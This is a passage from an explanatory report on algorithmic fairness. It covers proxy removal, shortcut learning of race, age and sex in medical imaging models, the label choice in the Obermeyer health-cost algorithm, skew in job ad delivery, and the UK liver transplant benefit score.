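Similar effects appeared in a small neural network trained on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict who was wearing lipstick. One version also received a separate feature recording whether each person was wearing earrings.

| People in the photographs | Share of test set | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
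| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature lowered accuracy by 1 point overall and by 11 points for people who wore both, but raised it by 26 points for the worst-served group. So unequal effects are not always a reason to keep a feature. The same happened when researchers hid words such as "gay" and "Chinese" from a model that detected abusive online comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the model recognized abusive comments more evenly across identity terms, with the largest gap shrinking from 70.1 points to 28.4. Much of the loss was on abusive comments that contained "gay", where accuracy dropped by 40 points.

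Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a version of the lipstick model that used both hair colour and earrings, accuracy for people who wore only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Prince and Schwarcz expect legal bans to have the same effect, because a model that loses an obvious proxy can use less obvious ones, which are harder for a regulator to find.

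### Simpler models and the value of group membership

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) shows that simplifying a model can itself put a group at a disadvantage, although simple models are often recommended because they are easier to check for bias. In the paper's model, a college ranks applicants by a function of their features. Two people with the same features are equally qualified whatever their group, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that earn a high rank. Simplifying means ignoring some features and giving everyone who matches on the rest the same average score. Short decision trees and scoring rules that drop a variable both do this.

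Suppose the college stops reading essays. In this invented example, applicants with the same grades are worth 80 points if their essays are strong and 40 if they are weak. Half of the advantaged group and a quarter of the disadvantaged group write strong essays, perhaps because their schools had different resources. While the college reads the essays, knowing an applicant's group does not improve its predictions. Once it stops, everyone with those grades gets the same score, which is 55 if the groups are equal in size. Knowing the group now improves predictions, because the average is 60 in the advantaged group and 50 in the disadvantaged group. A college that cares only about accuracy therefore has a new reason to mark down the disadvantaged group, either directly or through a proxy.

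Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simplification of this kind creates such an incentive. They also prove that there is always a more complicated rule that admits students who are at least as qualified on average and at least as many from the disadvantaged group. At some admission rate, that rule does strictly better on both. In the example, the college could read the essays of disadvantaged applicants and move up those who wrote strong ones. The theorem covers only simplification by grouping and averaging, and it does not imply that every complex model is fairer than every simple one.

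A field experiment by Agan and Starr suggests that this incentive matters in practice. After some US localities barred employers from asking about criminal records, racial gaps in callbacks grew. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records used race as a clue to them. Training a model to minimize error would similarly favor using the available data as clues to hidden information.

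### Remove proxies, include the attribute, or judge the results?

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, trace much of the disagreement to two theories of discrimination law. Anticlassification holds that decision-makers should not sort people by traits such as race. Antisubordination holds that the law should improve the position of groups that society has kept down. Deleting the protected attribute and its proxies fits anticlassification. Correcting a disparity often requires using the attribute, so it fits antisubordination instead.

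Anyone removing proxies must decide where to stop. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that there is no obvious point at which a relevant feature becomes too closely correlated with a protected one to use, or relevant enough to keep despite the correlation. The employer's test score, for example, is correlated with group membership but is also the only direct evidence of ability.

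Including the attribute in training can stop proxies from taking its place. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) recommends giving a hiring model race during training and hiding it when the model makes decisions. In the test example, a model trained with group membership learns to predict ½ × score + 30 for group A and ½ × score + 25 for group B. A proxy gains no weight in training because the model already has group membership. If the employer then uses the average constant, 27.5, for everyone, both applicants who scored 60 get a prediction of 57.5. As before, the predictions are too low on average for group A and too high for group B.

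Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes a paradox in United States law, under which a firm must ignore protected attributes to avoid treating people differently but must consider them to avoid a disparate effect. Many organizations also lack records of these attributes. They can guess an attribute from other features, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that decisions unrelated to the guessed attribute may still be related to the true one.

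Suppose that in four equally large districts, 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of residents belong to group A and the rest to group B. The best guess of a resident's group is A in the first two districts and B in the other two. A lender that approves everyone in the first and third districts, and nobody elsewhere, approves half of each guessed group, but 65% of the actual group A and 35% of the actual group B.

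A third approach would judge a system by its decisions, whatever features it uses. *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (Swisher, 2026) proposes that US law presume discrimination when the mutual information between a system's decisions and a protected trait exceeds a set limit. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. Plaintiffs would no longer have to identify which feature caused a disparity.

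The limit would have to be very low. If a model selects 70% of one group and 30% of another of equal size, its decisions carry only about 0.12 bits of information about group membership, out of a possible 1. At selection rates of 50% and 40%, which just meet the four-fifths benchmark that US regulators use for hiring, the figure is 0.007. The measure also doesn't show whether a difference comes from a proxy or from qualifications. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a 2025 article, suggests instead that lawmakers gradually develop caps on a variable's proxy power, and that plaintiffs look for less discriminatory alternatives, if they can get the data to test them.

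Dwork and colleagues warn that equal selection rates can hide bad treatment. A firm could meet such a target by picking unqualified members of a group, then point to their failures as a reason to avoid the group. Their alternative is to require that a system treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) gives the probabilities of each outcome for person x, D measures how much two people's probabilities differ, and d measures how different the two people are for the decision being made. Someone has to choose d, ideally in public. If a regulator decided that applicants with the same test score are alike, d would be zero for the two people who scored 60, and the employer would have to give them the same chance of a job. If the regulator measured similarity by expected ability instead, the employer could keep treating them as 5 points apart.

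## Do medical image models use race, sex or age as a shortcut?

Developers can't remove race or sex from an image by deleting a column, as they could with a table. But medical images allow unusually direct tests of whether a protected attribute causes unfair errors, because hospitals have released large collections of X-rays with each patient's age, sex and sometimes race. Researchers can alter the training data, retrain a model and see which patients it then misdiagnoses. The first shortcut they documented in detail was the hospital where the image came from.

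### The hospital as a shortcut

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

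The network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images. AUC measures how often a model ranks an image with pneumonia above one without. The combined score was higher because recognizing the hospital is enough to get most of these comparisons right, since Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images and NIH supplied 80% of the others. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

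A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left and right, but most regions of the image also revealed the hospital.

To test whether differences in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.

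Training on data from a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates.

Later researchers found similar losses. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) that their models lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) on outside data, though most still detected over 85% of cases.

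### Reading race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believed no one could do. For chest X-rays, the AUC was about 0.97 or higher in each of three datasets, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when a network trained on one dataset was tested on another. For mammograms, it was 0.81.

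The researchers tested whether other patient characteristics could explain how the models predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The researchers then altered the chest X-rays to see what would remove the information about race.

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
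|---|---|
| None | about 0.98 |
| Bone and other bright areas clipped | 0.95–0.96 |
| Resolution reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Most influential regions covered | 0.67 or higher |

Images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels still contained some information about race, and networks could usually predict race almost as well from one ninth of an image as from the whole. They also predicted it well from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Blurring the images made the predictions much less accurate, but would probably hide signs of disease too.

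Disease may still have played some part, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos but race poorly, and they apparently relied on other patient characteristics to predict race. How networks recover race from X-rays was still unexplained in 2026, according to *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*.

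### Detecting race is not the same as using it

Training a network to predict race shows only that the images contain information about race. An earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), *Reading Race*, tested whether a diagnostic network also contains this information. The researchers trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its inner features. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86, so a diagnostic network can carry information about race even when it was not trained to predict it.

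A model can encode a patient's race without using it to make a diagnosis. To show that a model uses race, researchers have to change the race information inside the model and check whether its diagnoses change. To show that this use is unfair, they also have to check whether the gap in errors between groups changes. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but they based this on disparities that others had reported and did not run such a test.

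Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, designed one. Their method, ShorT, has four steps:

1. Give a diagnostic network a second output that predicts the patient's age, so that both outputs share the same inner features.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen number. A positive number makes the shared features carry more information about age, and a negative number makes them carry less.
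3. Train many versions with different multipliers. For each one, measure how accurately a new layer can predict age from the frozen features, and how much the diagnostic error rates vary with age.
4. Check whether versions that carry more information about age are also less fair.

The researchers trained 125 versions of a network to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in NIH chest X-rays. They repeated the experiment after discarding some patients to widen the age difference between those with and without effusion, and again after discarding others to remove that difference. They measured age information by the error in predicting age, so a lower error means more age information, and a negative correlation between this error and unfairness indicates a shortcut.

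| Training data | Difference in average age | AUC for effusion | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Widened difference | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The amount of age information in the network's features did not reliably indicate how fair it was across datasets. Among versions that could predict age to within about nine years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the widened data. The features contained similar information about age, but using it helped the network substantially only in the widened data.

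ShorT also detected a race shortcut in a model for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Some versions with less race information were fairer and just as accurate. Brown and colleagues found no clear age shortcut for acne in a skin model, although acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average and the model was much less sensitive for older people. They suggest that acne may look different or be labeled less reliably in older patients.

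The results for acne and effusion were close. The correlation was −0.18 for acne, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and −0.22 for effusion, which counted as a shortcut. The test also shows only whether a shortcut is present, not how much of the unfairness it causes.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same link on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute, the training method and its settings. They focused on underdiagnosis, in which a model wrongly labels a sick patient healthy, and found that its rate differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

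Models whose features carried more demographic information generally had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognizing X-rays with no abnormality, 0.71 for race in recognizing effusion, and 0.59 for sex in recognizing pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Brown and colleagues found little relation, but they compared models trained on different datasets, so the results don't conflict. These correlations are weaker evidence of cause than ShorT because a setting that increases demographic information could also widen the gap in some other way.

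Several training methods closed the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of AUC. One of them, DANN, trains the features so that a second network cannot predict the protected attribute from them. For some diagnoses, though, the reliability of the fairer models' probabilities differed more between groups.

The improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relation was weakly positive. Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the new gap into parts:

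gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

A model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the model at Stanford could not have helped much, because the gap there was already very small.

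Patients, disease rates and images differ between hospitals, and these differences may affect some groups more than others. Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model with the least demographic information gave smaller gaps between groups, on average, than choosing the model that was fairest at the original hospital. A developer without data from the new hospital could use this rule, but it does not guarantee fairness there.

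### When the disease really does vary with age

One objection to all this work is that age, sex and sometimes race are medically relevant. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. As with the employer's test, a model that uses such differences can be more accurate on average but still harm some people, in this case by missing more cancers in men or in people with darker skin.

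A disease can also look like ageing. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so removing signs of age from a model's features might also remove signs of glaucoma. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tries to distinguish this overlap from shortcut use in six foundation models. These are large networks, pretrained on many images, that developers can adapt to particular diagnoses.

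Sharma first finds a direction in the model's features that corresponds to age, by subtracting the average features of patients under 60 from those of patients aged 60 or over. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

x′ = x − (x · d)d

removes it from a patient's features, x. After doing the same for sex, Sharma retrains a simple classifier and measures how much the AUC falls. It fell in all 12 combinations of model and diagnosis, by 0.008 to 0.090.

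Sharma then pairs each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, and repeats the test. Age and sex no longer help predict who is sick in these pairs, so shortcuts based on them should stop helping, but real signs of disease should still help. Removing any two directions reduces accuracy somewhat, so Sharma subtracts the average loss from removing directions built from randomly shuffled ages and sexes. The remaining loss is too small to distinguish from zero in this test. Sharma concludes that the original losses came from shortcuts.

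That conclusion may be too strong. When Sharma deliberately made diseased eyes resemble older ones, removing age and sex lowered the AUC by 0.125 among all patients but by only 0.007 in the matched test, because the classifier had recovered most of the missing information from related features. The matched test could therefore miss a modest biological overlap. Sharma also found only 79 pairs in PAPILA, one of the glaucoma datasets, and could match them on age but not on sex.

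The results are more worrying for fine-tuning, in which developers train a foundation model further on their own data. In the PAPILA dataset, the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients. Fine-tuning left the AUC almost unchanged, at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and glaucoma score among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. A developer who checked only the AUC would have missed this increase. In a larger dataset where age was less closely tied to glaucoma, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation only from 0.11 to about 0.15.

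### Labels, scanners and a shared threshold

Labels that are wrong more often for one group, like the recruiters' ratings of job applicants, could also produce these gaps or hide them. Many X-ray collections take their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports, so any disease the radiologists overlooked is missing from the labels.

Some foundation models learn without disease labels, but they still depend on human judgement because they learn from X-rays and the reports radiologists wrote about them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one of these models, CheXzero, on 666 X-rays that three radiologists had also read. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better on three findings, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between demographic groups than theirs did.

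On the Boston X-rays, CheXzero wrongly cleared women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often, but it also raised fewer false alarms in those groups. This pattern can occur even when a model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every group. If one group's scores are all slightly lower, the same threshold for reporting disease will produce fewer false alarms and more missed cases in that group.

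Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern to be common. They trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers on features from nine pretrained networks and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford, with median differences of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

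Among Boston patients under 40, the median model raised false alarms on 13% of the X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients, compared with 28% of those from White patients. When the finding was present, the model detected it in 50% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70% of those from White patients. Because the model missed illness more often in Hispanic patients, their lower rate of false alarms was not an advantage.

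The AUC finding is tentative because the tests could have missed sizeable differences. In Boston, the gap for a typical model would have had to be about 0.08 to be statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests, but the median observed gap was 0.06. AUC did differ significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, so a shared threshold does not explain every disparity.

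The threshold also doesn't explain why scores differ between groups. They could differ because the model uses race as a shortcut, or because the disease is more severe or easier to see in one group. Pretraining on racially balanced data did not reduce the gap in false alarms, and a network with random, untrained features produced a similar gap. This suggests that pretraining was not the main source of the gap, but a classifier trained on those features could still have learned a shortcut from the diagnostic data.

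Differences in how hospitals take images could also contribute. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant racial difference in AUC that disappeared within each hospital. The hospitals served different mixes of racial groups, so a difference between hospitals could look like one between races. Some X-rays also pass through the patient from front to back and others from back to front, often depending on whether the patient can stand. In 88 models, a significant racial gap in false alarms remained when comparing patients at the same hospital, in the same age band and with the same X-ray view.

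## How can the choice of what to predict or maximise produce unfair results?

A model that predicts pneumonia from X-rays is predicting what the doctor wants to know. In many other systems, the quantity of interest, such as a patient's need for care, isn't recorded, so developers train the model to predict something that is. They also decide what the system should maximise, such as clicks or years of life, and how to add up its errors across people. Any of these decisions can disadvantage a group, even if the model meets its objective perfectly.

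### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to score patients and find those who need the help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Industry estimates at the time suggested that tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year.

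The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict their total medical costs the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. Doctors received the scores of their other patients above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

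The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they also had the algorithm's inputs and scores and knew its objective, so they could compare the scores with both cost and health. They tested calibration, which requires that

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the risk score, Y is an outcome, and each side is the average outcome among patients of one race with that score.

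Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have nearly equal costs, but the Black patients were sicker. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses can mislead if one group sees doctors less often, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

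Both results are possible because equally sick patients did not cost the same. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and specialist care, though more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, doctors' biases and lower trust in the health system. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition adds $2,500 to a White patient's yearly costs and $2,000 to a Black patient's. With a threshold of $10,000, White patients would then qualify with four conditions, but Black patients would need five.

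To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a version without the health gap. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to any model in advance. A second experiment gives a better idea of what developers could achieve. The researchers trained three new models with the same features and procedure, changing only the label.

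| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting patients' illness instead of their cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the patients selected. The patients selected this way also accounted for less spending, which matters to an insurer whose main aim is to save money.

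Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the features or training process. With the new label, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction. The reduction measures how much better the scores matched illness, not how many more Black patients received help. Illness is also only a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit from the programme, since hospitals assume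 that the sickest patients benefit most.

### Are the cost records at fault?

In their earlier abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), the researchers placed the cause of the bias "not in the procedure for prediction, or the underlying data" but in the algorithm's objective. In the full paper, nine months later, they concluded that developers must change the data they feed the algorithm, specifically the labels. The two accounts are compatible because the labels are a column in the dataset and also define what the algorithm is trained to predict.

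Mhasawade and colleagues put more weight on why costs differ. They argue that cost is a biased label because structural racism limits Black Americans' access to care. On this view, the records reflect a real injustice, and predicting cost would have done far less harm if access had been equal.

But calling this a data fault suggests the wrong remedy. The costs were accurate, and, as with the recruiters' ratings, more records of the same kind would not have helped. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* made a similar distinction in 2019: more data can correct a fault in the data, but a program with faulty assumptions needs an audit. The label experiment shows that the design also contributed, because changing the label changed the racial mix while the patients and features stayed the same. Unequal access created the difference between the groups, but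 the developers controlled only the choice of label, which turned that difference into lower priority for Black patients.

Label choice bias can also make a fairness correction backfire. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that improving calibration on a biased label, for instance by fitting a separate model for each group, can introduce unfairness in the outcome that matters. In the invented example, if the groups were the same size, a model that sees only the number of conditions would predict costs of about $2,250 per condition, and patients of both races would qualify with five conditions. Separate models would predict each group's costs correctly, but White patients would then qualify with four.

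### Who sees an advertisement

Advertising platforms choose an objective too. An employer can aim a job advertisement at everyone, but the platform decides who among them sees it. On Facebook, advertisers compete in an automatic auction for each space on a user's screen, and the advertisement with the highest total value wins. In simplified form,

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

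The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action such as a click, and the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will take that action. Either other advertisers' bids or this prediction can make an ad's audience uneven.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found evidence that advertising prices can produce unfair results. They ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it at both sexes, but over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest among women could not explain the gap. They concluded that other advertisers were paying more to reach young women. An algorithm that maximises views for a given budget will then show the advertisement mainly to men.

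Suppose the job advertisement is worth 0.5 cents for every user, while competing advertisements are worth 0.4 cents for men and 0.6 cents for women. The employer wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, although neither the employer nor the platform set out to exclude women.

Predicted relevance can skew who sees an advertisement even when everyone costs the same to reach. Suppose competing advertisements are worth 0.5 cents for all users, and the employer bids $1 per click. If the platform predicts that 0.6% of men and 0.4% of women will click, the employer's advertisement is worth 0.6 cents for men and 0.4 cents for women, so again only men see it.

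Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) isolated this second mechanism in *Discrimination through Optimization*. They ran advertisements for different jobs at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so price competition should have affected them all alike. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

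These differences could have come from the reactions of the first people to see each advertisement. To check, the researchers made some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank picture but software could still read the original. The audiences were skewed much as before, which shows that the platform was predicting relevance from the image itself. The experiments also supported the price mechanism, because the same advertisement reached mostly men when its budget was very low and mostly women when its budget was high.

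A platform might defend such predictions on the grounds that some groups are more likely to be qualified. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore compared who saw ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries. The audiences still differed by sex in line with the existing workforces on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, so this kind of skew is not inevitable.

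Facebook has changed its advertising system since these experiments. A 2019 settlement with civil rights groups restricted how US advertisers could target housing, job and credit advertisements, but it did not change the auction. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's owner, Meta, built a system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen a housing advertisement with those of everyone eligible to see it. The system then adjusts the bidding to narrow any difference. Meta introduced it in January 2023 and said it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements.

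Imana and colleagues (2025) found in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the system reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement covered only the United States and was due to end in June 2026. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's delivery of job advertisements to Dutch users discriminated by sex.

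### Counting the years a liver transplant adds

Few people would object to using donated livers to save as many years of life as possible. This is one of the aims of NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, which the UK introduced in 2018. The other is to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Previously, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain that the new scheme ranks most patients nationally by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score combines a model of survival on the waiting list with a model of survival after a transplant:

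score = predicted days alive with a transplant − predicted days alive without one

Both predictions cover only the next five years, so the calculated gain from a transplant cannot exceed about 1,826 days. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 27 more years and the older patient 11. But when only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 2 years and the older patient gains 4, so the older patient ranks higher.

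Researchers modelled the score with data from patients at the Edinburgh transplant unit. The two age groups below had equally severe liver disease but very different predictions.

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

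The time limit makes survival after a transplant look almost the same at any age, so the ranking depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without one. The model predicts that older people would die much sooner. Some of that difference may be real, but the researchers caution that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. A longer time limit would count the later years that younger patients could gain, but it would not correct any such distortion.

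In August 2023 agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. This is a simple average, so differences in illness or blood group could explain part of the gap. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues called for greater transparency about how the score works.

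PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, explains that the designers chose five years because they had no longer-term data. Ranking patients as though later years had no value was still a design decision. The organisations asked for the score to give more weight to years beyond the fifth and to take account of quality of life. Some patients described years on the list in which they could not work or sleep, but the score gives no weight to relieving such suffering unless it also affects survival.

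In 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, responded to the criticism by saying that it has to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. Some evidence supports this defence. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, death rates on the list evened out across ages, and short-term deaths on the list fell. The earlier arrangement therefore also had an age gap, which disadvantaged older people.

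The evidence over a longer period is less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10–11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Survival in the year after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period, so a comparison of before and after cannot isolate the effect of the score.

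NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped the score from counting whether a patient was in hospital. A formal review followed. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from September 2025, says the review's draft recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed a score based on need, including quality of life, and an appeals process. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. It welcomed the proposals but complained that some changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

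By December 2025 the committee had finished its review, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that implementation would follow, led by Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe co-wrote the critical letter in *The Lancet*. The score has never been used to allocate every liver; transplant centres choose who receives livers from donors declared dead after their circulation stopped. PSC Support reports that this discretion has shortened the wait for some of its members, and wants centres to keep it until the new scheme has proved fair.

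### Why a low average error can hide a neglected group

A model can predict the right quantity, over the right period, and still neglect a group because of how its objective combines errors. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days of home care patients need after an operation. In this invented example, 90% of patients belong to group A and need 10 days, and 10% belong to group B and need 20. Nothing in the records distinguishes the groups, so the model has to predict the same number, w, for everyone. Its average squared error is

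0.9 × (w − 10)² + 0.1 × (w − 20)²

This is lowest when w = 11. Group A then gets one day more than it needs, and group B gets nine days fewer. In general, if the minority's share is q and the groups' needs differ by d days, the prediction is wrong by q × d days for the majority and (1 − q) × d days for the minority, so the minority's error grows as its share shrinks.

Other objectives lead to different predictions from the same records.

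| What the model minimises (invented example) | Prediction | Error for group A | Error for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 10 days | 0 | 10 days too few |
| Average squared error | 11 days | 1 day too many | 9 days too few |
| The larger of the two groups' errors | 15 days | 5 days too many | 5 days too few |

Each prediction is the best possible one for its objective, so neither longer training nor more records in the same proportions would help group B. Squared error gives group B slightly more influence than absolute error does, because it penalises large mistakes more heavily. Minimising the larger of the two groups' errors treats the groups equally but makes the prediction worse for 90% of patients.

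A group can also lose out because its outcomes are harder to predict, even if it is as large as the other group. Suppose each group has 500 people and the developers can choose between two models. The first is wrong about 6% of group A and 30% of group B, which makes 180 mistakes. The second is wrong about 14% of group A and 24% of group B, which makes 190. Developers who minimise the average error will choose the first model, although group B fares worse than group A under both. The second model would make 30 fewer mistakes in group B but 40 more in group A.

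Developers can instead train a model to minimise error for the worst-off group. Those who train language models on people's preferences face a similar decision about whose preferences to average. But minimising average error does not always mean less accurate predictions for one group. If the hospital recorded a feature that separated the two groups, a sufficiently flexible model could predict 10 days for one and 20 for the other, with zero error for both.

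## How do model design, compression and privacy methods shift errors between groups?

Engineering decisions that seem unrelated to fairness can also shift errors between groups, even when the data and the label stay the same. Examples include choosing a network because it did well on a benchmark, deleting part of it so that it fits on a phone, and adding noise during training to protect the privacy of the people in the records.

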